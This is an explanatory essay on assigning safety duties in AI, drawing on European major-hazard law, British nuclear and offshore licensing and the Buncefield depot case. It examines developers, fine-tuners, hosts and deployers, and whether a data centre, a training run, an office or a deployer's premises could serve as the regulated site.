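# Who carries the safety duty for AI when the hazard has no single site

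## What is a duty holder, and who are the parties in AI?

A duty holder is the person or organisation on whom the law places a safety duty before any harm occurs. The term comes from the regulation of workplaces and hazardous industry. A company that stores chlorine, for example, must keep it in the tank, and an inspector can demand to see how it does so even when nothing has leaked. The duty holder for a chemical plant is usually easy to identify because one company runs the site. An artificial intelligence (AI) model, however, passes through several organisations between training and use, often in different countries, and each controls only part of what the model does. To assign a safety duty for AI, lawmakers have to choose among these organisations or divide the duty between them.

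Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) defines a duty holder as the person or organisation that creates the risk, and holds them legally responsible for managing it. British law mostly sets the result duty holders must achieve and lets them choose the method. They must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and for some high-risk activities they also need HSE's consent before they start. The definition works well when one party creates the risk, but is less helpful when several companies contribute to it.

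### Duty, liability, guilt and blame

Suppose a factory has a badly corroded valve on a tank of solvent, but the valve still holds. Under section 33 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, it is an offence to fail to discharge one of the Act's general duties, and HSE's *Health and safety law (criminal law)* confirms that a risk of harm is enough. HSE can serve an improvement notice requiring the company to fix the fault, or a prohibition notice requiring it to stop the activity. It can also prosecute.

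Now suppose the valve gives way and the vapour injures a worker. Liability, the obligation to pay compensation, arises only at this point. The worker claims in a civil court. The regulator has no part in the case because, as HSE's *Health and safety at work* explains, it neither enforces civil law nor sets the rules for such claims. An employer that made no mistake of its own can still owe compensation if one employee's negligence hurt another, and in most cases it must carry insurance to meet claims from its workers.

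Criminal guilt and moral blame have further conditions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of "responsible", following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causing an event, having a task or duty, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Most crimes require a prohibited act and a state of mind such as intention or recklessness, although regulatory offences often require only the act. Moral blame requires that the person could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. A technician who opened the corroded valve on instructions, with no way of knowing its condition, helped cause the leak but may deserve no blame for it.

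Naming the duty holder therefore does not settle who pays. A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Porter and colleagues say that liability requires actual harm, which leaves out an offence like the one in section 33. They also make causation a condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, points out that a party can be vicariously responsible for harm it did not contribute to.

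The difference between a prior duty and later liability matters in practice. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and, according to Porter and colleagues, she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. They accept that she was negligent but object that liability assigned after a crash tends to fall on the nearest human, whom they describe as a "liability sink". They see the same danger for a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation from an AI tool. A preventive duty on the company would at least give a regulator grounds to examine the engineering before anyone dies.

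Economists have asked when such duties are worth having, since the threat of paying compensation also encourages care. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the full harm, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Regulation looks better when a company could not pay or victims could never trace it, because the company then has too little to fear from the courts. Liability looks better when the company understands its activity far better than any official does. Both conditions seem to hold for AI, since the harm may be large and hard to trace, and most of the expertise is inside the companies.

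No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so the AI cannot hold a legal duty, and the duty has to fall on people or organisations.

### The Seveso model

Europe's main law on industrial accidents grew out of an accident on 10 July 1976, when an uncontrolled reaction at the ICMESA chemical plant in Meda, near Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin that fell most heavily on the neighbouring town of Seveso. Magenta (2026), in *Seveso, 50 years on*, reports that increased production rates and poor management of procedures contributed to the accident. The European Community adopted the first Seveso directive in 1982. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), applies to an "establishment", meaning the whole area under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present. The operator, roughly whoever runs or controls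 the site, must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove at any time that it has done so. The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) gives figures of over 11,000 installations and under 22 major accidents a year between 2019 and 2022. Those figures are encouraging, but we cannot tell from them how much naming a single operator helped, because the directive also requires inspections and emergency plans.

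### What a regulator needs from a duty holder

An inspector has to be able to find the duty holder, so the Seveso operator must send the authority its name, its registered place of business, the full address of the site, and the name and position of the person in charge.

Nuclear licensing, where the stakes are very high, goes much further. Under *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the current guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), an applicant must be a body corporate, and ONR presumes that it will be a UK organisation. An applicant owned by another company must still show that it will be the "controlling mind" on the site, with independent authority there. An applicant must also have secure rights over the land, including exclusive occupation, until the site no longer needs a licence, which for a power reactor can mean several hundred years.

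Under ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities*, the licensee is responsible for safety, so it must understand the plant and its hazards and control what happens on the site. It may hire contractors, but it must keep enough expertise of its own to specify their work, supervise it and judge whether it is good enough. ONR calls this being an "intelligent customer". The licensee must also have a design authority, a body within the company that understands the reactor's design and approves every change, even when an outside vendor produced the design. A hospital that buys an AI tool would struggle to meet a similar standard.

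A duty holder's finances matter because precautions cost money and a penalty means little to a company with no assets. A nuclear licensee needs adequate financial resources and approved insurance against harm to third parties. If it will generate electricity for supply, it also needs an approved plan to pay for decommissioning.

The last requirement is that the duty holder can stop the activity. A prohibition notice achieves nothing unless the company that receives it can do so, and a plant operator generally can, by closing a valve or cutting the power.

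Few duty holders face the full nuclear list, and an ordinary employer owes duties under the 1974 Act without needing a licence. But a duty must still match the party's powers to some extent. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, proportionate, achievable with the holder's capabilities and support, and compatible with the holder's other duties. Their example of an unachievable task is having a driver take over instantly from an autonomous vehicle.

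### The parties in the AI value chain

*Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) defines the AI value chain as the organisational process of developing an AI system and then putting it into use. The steps include defining the problem, collecting data, training and testing the model, integrating it into software and deploying it, though not always in that order. One company may carry out all the steps, or several may divide them.

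Whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model and alter it. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights itself or leaves them with a host under contract, and customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

The developer is the organisation that trains a general-purpose model. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of data, to suit it to a task. A host stores weights for others to download or runs the model on its computers for them. A deployer puts the resulting system to use in its own work or service, and a user is the person who types the request or gives the agent its goal. What each of them can do differs a good deal:

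| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Its training data and test results; requests that reach the API | Weights, filters and terms of access | One customer's access, or the whole service |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Its training data and test results; little of what others do with copies | Its own later versions | Its own service and download page, but no copy that others hold |
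| Fine-tuner with the weights | Its added data and its own tests; little of the original training | The weights of its version | Its own service, but no copy it has passed on |
| Host | Accounts, downloads or computing traffic; the content of requests only in some arrangements | Who may upload, download or rent computers | The download page or the running service |
| Deployer | The setting, the staff, the people affected and the results | Instructions, permissions, human checks and choice of model | Its own use |
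| User | Their own requests and the answers | The requests; with the weights, the model too | Their own use or copy |

Beyond the user there is often someone who took no part in any of this and bears the result, such as a patient. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call this person the recipient. (They also use "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model and "user" for the bank or hospital that works with it, so their terms sit one step away from the ones in the table.)

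Reed and colleagues describe what each party knows about the risks. Developers know their models' limitations and typical failures, but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt models for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable. The organisation that uses the finished system understands its setting best, but may never hear of a failure that someone found upstream. Reed and colleagues give three reasons for these gaps. Companies keep what they know about risks confidential, a company may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks come only from combining several companies' components, so they first appear in use.

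Better paperwork would help with the secrecy. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommends in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that developers tell deployers about intended uses, and that deployers report refinements and actual effects back. Risks that arise from a combination of parts are harder to address, because no party has the information to pass on until somebody tests the whole system. Reed and colleagues also cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only where one party has both knowledge and control. In a long AI value chain, perhaps nobody has both for the system as a whole.

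One company can have more than one role. In Engler and Renda's simplest case, a warehouse company builds and runs its own system for allocating tasks to its workers, so it is both developer and deployer. Many large developers also host their own models and sell finished applications. NTIA describes a deployer that fine-tunes a model as a downstream developer as well.

Contracts can separate the company that builds an AI system from the one that controls it. Engler and Renda describe a contractor that builds a fraud-detection system into a bank's software. Under the draft EU law they examined, the bank could have carried the main duties for a system that it controlled but had not built and might not fully understand. A company that builds on someone else's model through an API may sell a product that it cannot fully observe.

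Hospitals already buy systems with this structure. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, gives the example of a tool that checks X-rays for lung cancer. Its maker buys a voice-recognition model from another company to add doctors' spoken comments to the report, then sells the combined system to a hospital. Brown warns that small firms selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk, and that they need a way to report problems to the supplier who can fix them.

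### A running example

Suppose a developer in country A trains a general-purpose model, offers it at first only through an API, and later publishes the weights. A firm in country B downloads them and fine-tunes the model to summarise patient records. A platform in country C hosts the fine-tuned model, and a hospital group in country D downloads it and deploys it on its wards. An unidentified person in country E downloads another copy, trains away its refusals and uses it to break into companies' computers.

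In D, a summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and a doctor who relied on the summary prescribes penicillin. The doctor is the easiest person to blame, but the hospital group could have compared a sample of summaries with the full records before letting staff depend on them. The firm in B could have tested for this kind of omission. The developer in A may have known that its model drops details from long documents, and may or may not have published a warning. The platform in C probably never checked for the problem.

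In the break-ins, the person in E is plainly at fault, but has no known address and may have no money. The developer could have measured how easily an outsider can remove the refusals before it published the weights, or kept the model behind its API, where it could still close an account. The firm in B may have weakened the refusals without noticing. The platform can take down its download page, but that does nothing about the copy in E. The hospital group had no part in the break-ins.

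According to *What's my role?*, duties can fail because nobody assigns them, two parties hold the same one, or nobody tells the holder. All of these could happen here. If the law required both the developer and the fine-tuner to test for omissions, each might leave the testing to the other. If it required neither to test, the hospital might assume that somebody had. The authorities have a similar problem. Health inspectors in D can enter the hospital but may have no power over the developer, while a regulator in A has power over the developer but may not consider a patient in D its responsibility. Which party should have had to do what, and when, and which authority should have checked?

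## How does major-hazard law pick the operator of a site?

European law on major accidents gives nearly all the preventive duties at a hazardous site to its operator. At most chemical plants, one company owns the land, employs the staff and writes the procedures, so the operator is easy to identify. The legal definition of "operator" matters when different companies do these things. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, which exploded in 2005, a joint-venture company was formally in charge, but one shareholder's employees ran the site. The court needed an eleven-week trial to decide who had been in control.

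### From manufacturer to operator

The first Seveso directive, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982), placed the duty on the "manufacturer", a term that covered any person in charge of an industrial activity. Industrial activities included refining petroleum and storing dangerous substances above a set quantity, so a storage company that made nothing could be a manufacturer. The directive did not define a site. The closest it came was a rule on notifying the authorities, which required a manufacturer with several installations less than 500 metres apart to add up the dangerous substances in all of them.

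Seveso II, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), applied to establishments instead of activities. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Seveso II general presentation and explanation of requirements*, the presence of dangerous substances in an establishment became the only test of whether the law applied. The operator became whoever "operates or holds" an establishment or installation. Member states could extend the definition to a party with "decisive economic power in the technical operation" of the establishment or installation.

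The current directive, Seveso III, changed the wording again. Article 3(9) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) defines the operator as whoever "operates or controls" an establishment or installation. Where national law provides for it, the term also covers a party delegated "decisive economic or decision-making power over the technical functioning" of either. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) explains the change only briefly, as a clarification that would bring the definition closer to the one in the Industrial Emissions Directive, the EU's law on pollution from large plants.

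Replacing "holds" with "controls" makes sense because a landlord can hold a site without any say in how the staff run it. The reference to decision-making power helps cover a contractor that has authority to start up and shut down a plant but does not pay for it.

### Taking the definition apart

The company that operates a site usually also controls it. Sometimes, though, a contractor runs the plant from day to day and the owner can overrule the contractor's crew. The directive's definition of an operator is wide enough to cover both companies, but its duties apply to "the operator", as if there were always just one. National authorities have to decide which company that is.

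The words about decisive power apply only in countries that have adopted them. The power must be decisive, so a right to be consulted is not enough. It must cover technical decisions about the plant, such as whether to replace a corroded pipe or shut down a reactor, and not just the company's dividend. Someone must also have delegated it. A specialist firm hired to run a refinery's process units, with authority to stop them, would meet all three conditions.

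Major-hazard law defines an establishment as the area under an operator's control, and an operator as the party that operates or controls the establishment. Because these definitions are circular, an inspector has to find out who controls which tanks and pipes before drawing the boundary. This causes no problem at a fenced plant with one company inside. Where control is mixed, the answer affects how large the establishment is, and so how strict the rules are.

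British law has a simpler test. Under the *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, known as COMAH, the operator is the person "in control of the operation of an establishment". The definition leaves out economic power, so a company does not become the operator merely because the plant depends on its money. If the plant has not been built yet, the operator is whoever proposes to control it or, if that is not known, the business that commissioned its design and construction. An inspector can therefore find a duty holder while the plant is still being designed and changes are cheap.

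### What the operator has to do

To the general duty to take all necessary measures and be able to prove it, the directive adds more specific ones. Some of them apply only to upper-tier establishments, the ones with larger quantities of dangerous substances:

- The operator of a new site must notify the authority a reasonable time before construction or operation begins. Besides the names and addresses, the notification covers the substances, their quantities and physical form, the activity, and anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. The operator must also give advance notice of significant changes and of permanent closure.
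- It must write a major-accident prevention policy, which covers its aims and the responsibilities of its managers, put the policy into practice, and review it at least every five years.
- At an upper-tier site it must send the authority a safety report. The report has to identify possible accidents and show that the design, operation and maintenance of the plant are adequately safe. After examining the report, the authority can prohibit the operator from using the site.
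- At an upper-tier site it must also prepare an emergency plan for the site itself and give the public authorities what they need to plan for the area outside.

All of this assumes an organisation with engineers, managers and records. A company that exists mainly to hold shares or sign contracts could hardly write a safety report, though it could put its name on one.

The EU had 11,059 establishments under the directive in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). About 43% were upper tier, and Germany had 34% of the total. The Commission reports an increase of 168 since 2018, but its 2018 figure for the same 27 countries was 10,836, which makes the increase 223. These are counts of sites, so a company with ten depots is counted ten times. On average, inspectors visited 65% of upper-tier sites at least once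 a year. Authorities scheduled visits to the others according to each site's hazards.

### Parents, tenants and neighbours

Suppose a parent company approves its subsidiary's annual budget but refuses to pay for a second level gauge on a petrol tank. The subsidiary still runs the tank, so it is the operator in the ordinary sense. In a country that has adopted the wording about decisive power, a regulator could argue that the parent held that power over the gauge. The word "delegated" weakens this argument, because the parent's power comes from owning the shares and nobody delegated it. In Britain, the regulator would have to show that the parent controlled the operation itself, for example by writing the subsidiary's procedures and instructing its managers. A parent can therefore underfund a plant and stay outside the British definition. But a rule that covered every such parent might also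 cover banks and minority shareholders with a veto over spending, and few of them would know how to run a plant.

Leased tanks are an easier case. If a fuel trader rents three tanks in a depot and the depot's staff still fill, gauge and empty them, the depot company controls the tanks and the trader is a customer. If the trader brings in its own staff and control system, it may have become the operator of a separate establishment. The lease is useful evidence of who was meant to do what, but the inspector also needs to know who has control in practice, such as who can stop the pump.

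The operator is harder to identify in a chemical park, where several manufacturers share a large site and a separate company may supply steam, treat the waste water and run the fire brigade. If that company also actually controls the manufacturers' plants, the park can be one establishment with one operator. More often each manufacturer controls its own reactors, and the park is then several establishments.

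Dividing a park in this way can take it out of the law altogether. To find out whether an establishment is covered, the authority divides the quantity of each substance present, *q*, by the threshold for that substance, *Q*, and adds up the results for substances with the same kind of hazard. The establishment is covered if

*q*₁/*Q*₁ + *q*₂/*Q*₂ + *q*₃/*Q*₃ + … ≥ 1.

Suppose five companies in a park each have a total of 0.4. None of them reaches 1, so none has to write a prevention policy, although the park as a whole has a total of 2. A single company running the same plants would have at least the duties of a lower-tier operator. The 500-metre rule of 1982 would not have combined the five totals, because it only added up installations that belonged to the same manufacturer.

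The directive has a rule on domino effects, where an accident at one site sets off or worsens an accident at another. The rule covers neighbouring sites that are each large enough to fall under the directive. The authority must identify the groups of sites where this could happen. The operators in each group must exchange information, allow for each other's hazards in their policies, safety reports and emergency plans, and cooperate in warning the public and any smaller neighbouring sites.

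Each operator is responsible for its own site, and no operator has to make the whole group safe. Suppose a fire in one company's solvent store could heat another company's tank of liquefied gas. The gas company has to learn about the solvent and plan for a fire. The rule on domino effects does not require the solvent company to move its store, even if that is the cheapest solution. The authority might still insist on the move under the general duty to take all necessary measures.

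### Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire and formed a huge cloud of vapour, which exploded. The accident killed nobody, but it injured 43 people and wrecked much of the neighbouring industrial estate. Claims came to more than £750 million. *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (Steel, 2009), the judgment in the civil case, sets out how it happened. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck at about three in the morning while a pipeline was still filling the tank. The high-level alarms depended on the same gauge, so they stayed silent. A separate switch should have closed the valves, but it was out of position after a recent test. Neither of the two supervisors on duty noticed that the reading had stopped changing.

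The tank was in a part of the depot that Total and Chevron used through a joint-venture company, Hertfordshire Oil Storage Limited (HOSL). Total owned 60% of HOSL and Chevron 40%. HOSL had no employees, and its board met twice a year for two hours. Total employed all 16 people who worked on the site.

The contracts were inconsistent about who the operator was. It was HOSL under agreements of 1988 and 1990, Fina (an oil company that Total later took over) under a 1992 agreement, and HOSL again from 1994. A lot of money depended on the answer, because Total and Chevron had agreed to meet the claims 60/40 only for the time being, leaving open who should bear them in the end.

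Total argued that HOSL's board had directed the site. It pointed out that HOSL had described its business in its annual reports as operating the storage facilities, that the site's general manager reported to the board, and that the supervisor who overfilled the tank had been on secondment to HOSL for years. Chevron, with HOSL's support, replied that Total ran everything and that the board was mainly a place to discuss budgets.

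Steel agreed with Chevron. He held that "operator" had no technical legal meaning and that the contracts could not settle who the operator was, so he looked for the party with authority to tell the supervisor how to fill a tank. Total hired, paid, promoted and disciplined the staff without asking HOSL's board. Its head office appraised the general manager and gave him a second job near Heathrow, and when Chevron's directors complained, they were told that Total's employees were no concern of theirs. The safety manual also came from head office, and nobody on the site could change it. Steel accepted that a manager could not responsibly run such a dangerous site without experienced managers above him, and only Total provided them.

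Steel concluded that Total was liable for the supervisor's negligence. He also found fault at Total's head office, because the control room had no proper written procedure for filling tanks, even after a near miss in 2003. An employer bears a heavy burden in showing that someone else controlled its employee, and Total had withdrawn several important witnesses. But the documents also indicated that Total controlled the filling of tanks, and Steel made a positive finding that it did.

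The judgment helps answer whether a parent company that controls a site's budget is its operator. HOSL's board approved spending for the site, but this did not amount to running it. Total was also a shareholder, but it was liable because its managers gave the instructions. The case is also relevant to leased or reserved tanks, because three of the depot's tanks held aviation fuel for Total alone, and the same control room ran them and the shared tanks.

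Steel said explicitly that he was not deciding who the operator was under COMAH. In January 2000 the general manager had sent HSE a notice naming Total's British company as the operator. Total's staff later wrote and submitted the safety report without giving HOSL's directors a copy. But after the explosion, HSE brought its COMAH charge against HOSL, not Total. Either the notice was correct and the duty had been Total's all along, or HSE charged the right company and the operator's own directors had never received the safety report for their site. Someone should have settled this in 2000. HOSL would clearly have failed the test for a nuclear licensee, which must be the controlling mind on its own site.

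In July 2010 the criminal case ended with Calvert Smith, in *Buncefield litigation case*, sentencing five companies. Chevron was not one of them. The fines and costs below are those given in IEMA's *Buncefield companies fined £5.35m for oil depot blaze* (2010):

| Company | Its part at the depot | Fine | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Employed the staff and ran the joint-venture site | £3.6 million | £2.6 million |
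| HOSL | The joint-venture company | £1.45 million | £1 million |
| British Pipeline Agency | Ran the neighbouring pipeline sites for their owners | £300,000 | £480,000 |
| Motherwell Control Systems | Installed and maintained the tank gauges | £1,000 | None listed |
| TAV Engineering | Made the separate high-level switch | £1,000 | None listed |

Total pleaded guilty to three charges of failing to protect staff and causing pollution, The Independent reported. The prosecutors did not need to prove that Total was the operator under COMAH, because an employer has duties under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* whoever operates the site, so the confusion over the operator did less damage than it might have. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield trial ends with modest fines for safety and pollution offences*, the judge criticised the companies for "slackness, inefficiency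 and a more or less complacent attitude to safety". Creedon (2010), in *MP calls Buncefield blast fines 'an insult'*, reported that politicians and campaigners thought the fines too lenient. The fines came to less than 1% of the civil claims, so Total had far more money at stake in the question of who controlled the supervisor than in the criminal penalty.

If a rule stops at the site boundary, the operator of a depot can be responsible for a tank while somebody else decides how fast it fills. Controllers at Kingsbury, away from the depot, set the flow in the pipeline that was filling Tank 912. Eight minutes before the explosion, they raised the flow without warning, which increased the overflow by more than 60%. Seveso III does not apply to pipelines and pumping stations outside the establishments it covers.

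### Licensees, operators and owners offshore

Seveso III also leaves out offshore oil and gas. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2010, while it was still considering how to respond to that year's oil rig accident in the Gulf of Mexico. It said it would either extend existing laws to offshore installations or propose a separate one. The EU chose a separate law, the Offshore Safety Directive of 2013, which Britain implemented mainly through its offshore safety case regulations of 2015.

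Offshore law starts with the licensee, the company or companies permitted to explore for or produce oil and gas in a particular area. Companies often share a licence, much as Total and Chevron shared Buncefield. The licensee normally appoints an operator to do the work, and the operator then has the main duty to prevent major accidents.

The licensee remains accountable for its choice of operator. It must tell the licensing authority in advance which company it wants to appoint. If the authority objects, the licensee must find another operator or take on the operator's responsibilities itself. In Britain, the licensee must also make sure the operator is capable and take all reasonable steps to see it does the job properly. If the operator later proves incapable, its duties pass to the licensee, which must propose a replacement.

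A similar requirement would have helped at the Buncefield oil depot. Total and Chevron would have had to propose one company as operator, and the authority could have asked at the start how a company with no staff would run the depot.

In British law, the duty holder also depends on the type of offshore installation. For a production installation, such as a platform that brings up oil from a field for twenty years, it is the operator that the licensee appointed, while for a non-production installation, such as a mobile drilling rig, it is the owner. The owner is whoever is entitled to control how the rig operates, so a bank that holds the legal title as security does not normally count. Either duty holder must write a safety case, the offshore counterpart of the safety report, and the regulator must accept it before the installation can operate.

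The distinction exists because rigs move, as AI models do, although models can also be copied. A rig may drill for one licensee in spring and another in autumn, but its crew, equipment and maintenance records largely stay with it. If the duty passed to each new customer, every few months a company that barely knew the rig would have to prove that it was safe. The owner knows the rig much better and can reuse its safety case from job to job, revising it where necessary.

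The rig's owner is responsible for the rig, but the well has its own operator, which is responsible for the well's design and for keeping the well under control. When a rig works alongside a platform, the duty holders must also tell the regulator beforehand how they will coordinate their safety management.

This division is sensible, but the two jobs overlap on the drill floor, where the rig's crew may be the first to see that a well is starting to flow. At the time of the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, BP was in charge of the well and Transocean supplied the rig and its drilling crew. Each company blamed the other afterwards. American law applied, but the work was divided much as it would be in British waters.

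## Where does site-based regulation fail for AI?

An inspector at a chlorine plant can walk up to the tank, read its gauge and, if necessary, have the plant shut down. Seveso III depends on inspectors being able to do this, and so on five assumptions about the hazard:

- The hazard has a place, with an address that inspectors can visit.
- It stays there, or leaves in amounts that somebody can measure. The law's thresholds are in tonnes.
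- One party controls it, and that party is the operator.
- The authority has power over the place. If an accident at an upper-tier site could cross a border, the home country must send its neighbour enough information to prepare, but the directive gives the neighbour no right to inspect.
- A stop order ends the hazard. The authority must prohibit the use of an establishment whose safety measures are seriously deficient. A closed plant may still have full tanks, but the operator can guard them until they are empty.

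These assumptions are only roughly true even of chemicals. At Buncefield, nobody could say for certain which company was in control. Borders were also a problem from the start. According to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012), France would not accept the cross-border provisions proposed for the first Seveso directive because it feared similar demands about its nuclear power stations. Member states needed another 18 months to agree.

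To regulate AI in the same way, lawmakers would have to decide what counts as the site. The candidates are the data centre that houses the computers, the training run, the developer's offices and the deployer's premises. (A training run is a process and not a place, but it has a beginning, an end and usually one company in charge.)

### The data centre

A large data centre looks a lot like a Seveso establishment, with an address, a fence and heavy electricity use. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which uses data from the research group Epoch AI, shows 96 of the largest AI sites, 76 operating and 20 under construction. The EU alone has more than a hundred times as many Seveso establishments. A large AI site would also be hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that electricity use gives a rough measure of computing, and that infrared images can reveal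 the heat from an undeclared data centre.

It is hard to say who controls a data centre, because the power supply, the building, the machines and the computing service can each have a different owner (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)*). A technology company may own the whole site, rent an empty building and fill it with its own machines, or rent computing from a company that owns and runs the machines. Meta does more than one of these. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Prometheus, the supercluster Meta built for its Muse models. Meta has also agreed to buy $12 billion of computing from another company, Nebius. Anthropic has signed about $530 billion of data-centre leasing deals, according to The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*.

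The owner of a data centre sometimes competes with the developer that rents it. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, reports that xAI, which develops its own models, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. If the law treated the owner of the data centre as the operator, xAI might have to write a safety report on a rival's model. Anthropic would have good commercial reasons not to give xAI the information.

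The owner of a data centre controls the electricity, the cooling and entry to the building. If it also rents out the computers, it can close a customer's account. It can often tell from the power draw and network traffic that a customer is training a large model. But it normally cannot read the customer's code or data, so it does not know what the model has learned and cannot change how the model behaves, except by switching it off. The owner of a fuel depot would be in a similar position if a tenant ran the depot with its own staff and control system.

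A law could require the owner to find out more. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that this raises serious constitutional problems in the United States if it means opening encrypted customer data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a less intrusive option, confidential computing, in which secure hardware lets a customer prove particular facts about a job without revealing its code or data. This could help a regulator check how much computing a training run used, but it would help much less in finding out whether the model leaves allergies out of patient summaries.

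Another problem is that a site's inventory doesn't show when a model has been copied elsewhere. Suppose a regulator adapted the Seveso inventory to AI and made every data centre list the models it stores. When petrol leaves a tank, the level falls, and an auditor can compare what came in with what went out. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so the data centre's inventory is still correct even though the hazard now exists in two places. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

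An inventory of chips would work better, because nobody can copy a chip by downloading it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities less widely than one might think, because running the model at scale still requires specialised computers, usually in large clusters. This is a good argument about uses that need thousands of copies running at once, but it is weaker for a single skilled user, since NVIDIA (2026) has described how to run frontier-class models on eight of its small DGX Spark desktop computers.

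A local authority can generally order a data centre to shut down, but its order may reach only part of a system. *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026), on the website of the open-source cloud software foundation CNCF, describes a test system with chips in Quebec and Atlanta and control software in Frankfurt. Three authorities would each have had power over one part of it. The order might also affect customers unconnected to the problem, while the developer moved its work elsewhere. Closing a data centre is a much better way to stop training than to stop the use of a finished model. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), training is very hard to relocate because the machines must stay closely synchronised, whereas a company can replicate a service that runs a finished model, provided it stays near its users.

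### The training run

If the training run is the site, it is usually clear who controls it, because the developer chooses the data and the method and decides when to stop. The computing a run uses can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which gives it something like a quantity. But a run may have no single location, which is a weakness in treating it as a site.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two data centres connected by a dedicated fibre-optic link so they can work together on one training job. GeekWire reported that they are roughly 700 miles and five states apart. Microsoft says it did this because it could no longer get enough land and power in one place.

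In what Kryś and colleagues call distributed training, one organisation coordinates computers in several places, so a duty on that organisation would still work. In what they call decentralised training, contributors pool their computers over the internet without a central coordinator, and it is unclear who would hold the duty. INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters, was trained on computers on different continents that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Such models performed worse than others of their size, and when Kryś and colleagues wrote, no project had completely eliminated central coordination. Large training runs with nobody in charge are therefore worth preparing for but not yet normal.

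A developer could also split a run among several data-centre companies to avoid attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a developer uses 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each of five companies. The total is

5 × 2.5 × 10²⁴ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is over the threshold, although none of the five companies sees more than a quarter of the threshold amount. This resembles the chemical park where five manufacturers each stay below the limit, except that here one developer is responsible for the whole total. In law the developer is still over the threshold. The difficulty is finding out, because the five companies would have to share information about their customers.

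The last assumption, about stop orders, is only partly true. An order can end a training run, but the developer may have saved earlier versions of the model. Most of the harm that lawmakers worry about also happens after training, when there is no longer a run to stop.

### The developer's offices

Managers at the developer's offices usually choose what to train, read the test results and decide whether to release the model, so an inspector who wants documents or interviews should probably start there. But the weights are likely to be in a data centre elsewhere, and the staff may work in several countries.

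An authority with power over the company can order it to close a hosted service, wherever the computers are, but cannot make it recall weights that other people have downloaded. Whether an order works depends on what the company controls, and the location of its offices hardly matters. A duty attached to the offices would in effect be a duty on the company.

### The deployer's premises

The hospital in country D, where a summary left out a patient's penicillin allergy, is in some ways the best site to regulate. It has an address, health inspectors can enter it, and one organisation decides how staff use the summaries. An order to stop using the tool would protect its patients immediately.

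But the hospital did not cause the fault and may not be able to correct it. The order would not help other hospitals that use the same fine-tuned model, and their inspectors might not hear about the problem. If the hospital used a hosted model, the model would not run on its premises. A regulator that treated every deployer as a site could easily have more sites to inspect than the Seveso authorities have, and most of those sites would have few staff who understand the model.

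The regulator could try to monitor use centrally, through the companies that run models for others. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that this is harder than monitoring training, which involves a few large customers with long jobs. Use consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software, and checking each one intrudes on users' privacy. Central monitoring would also miss the person in country E, who might run the downloaded weights at home, a site whose address no authority knows.

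### Who had decisive power in the running example?

Seveso III's wording on delegated decisive power would not fit AI word for word, because developers do not normally receive their power by delegation. The idea might still help to find the right party when there is no clear site. In the running example, it gives these answers:

| Stage | Who had decisive power | What that party could decide |
|---|---|---|
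| Training | The developer in A | The data, the method, the tests and when to stop |
| Release | The developer in A | Whether to keep the model behind its API or publish the weights |
| Modification | The firm in B for the medical version; the person in E for the version without refusals | What to train the copy to do, and whether to test it |
| Use | The hospital group in D on its wards; the person in E in the break-ins | Whether to use the model, for what, and with what checks |

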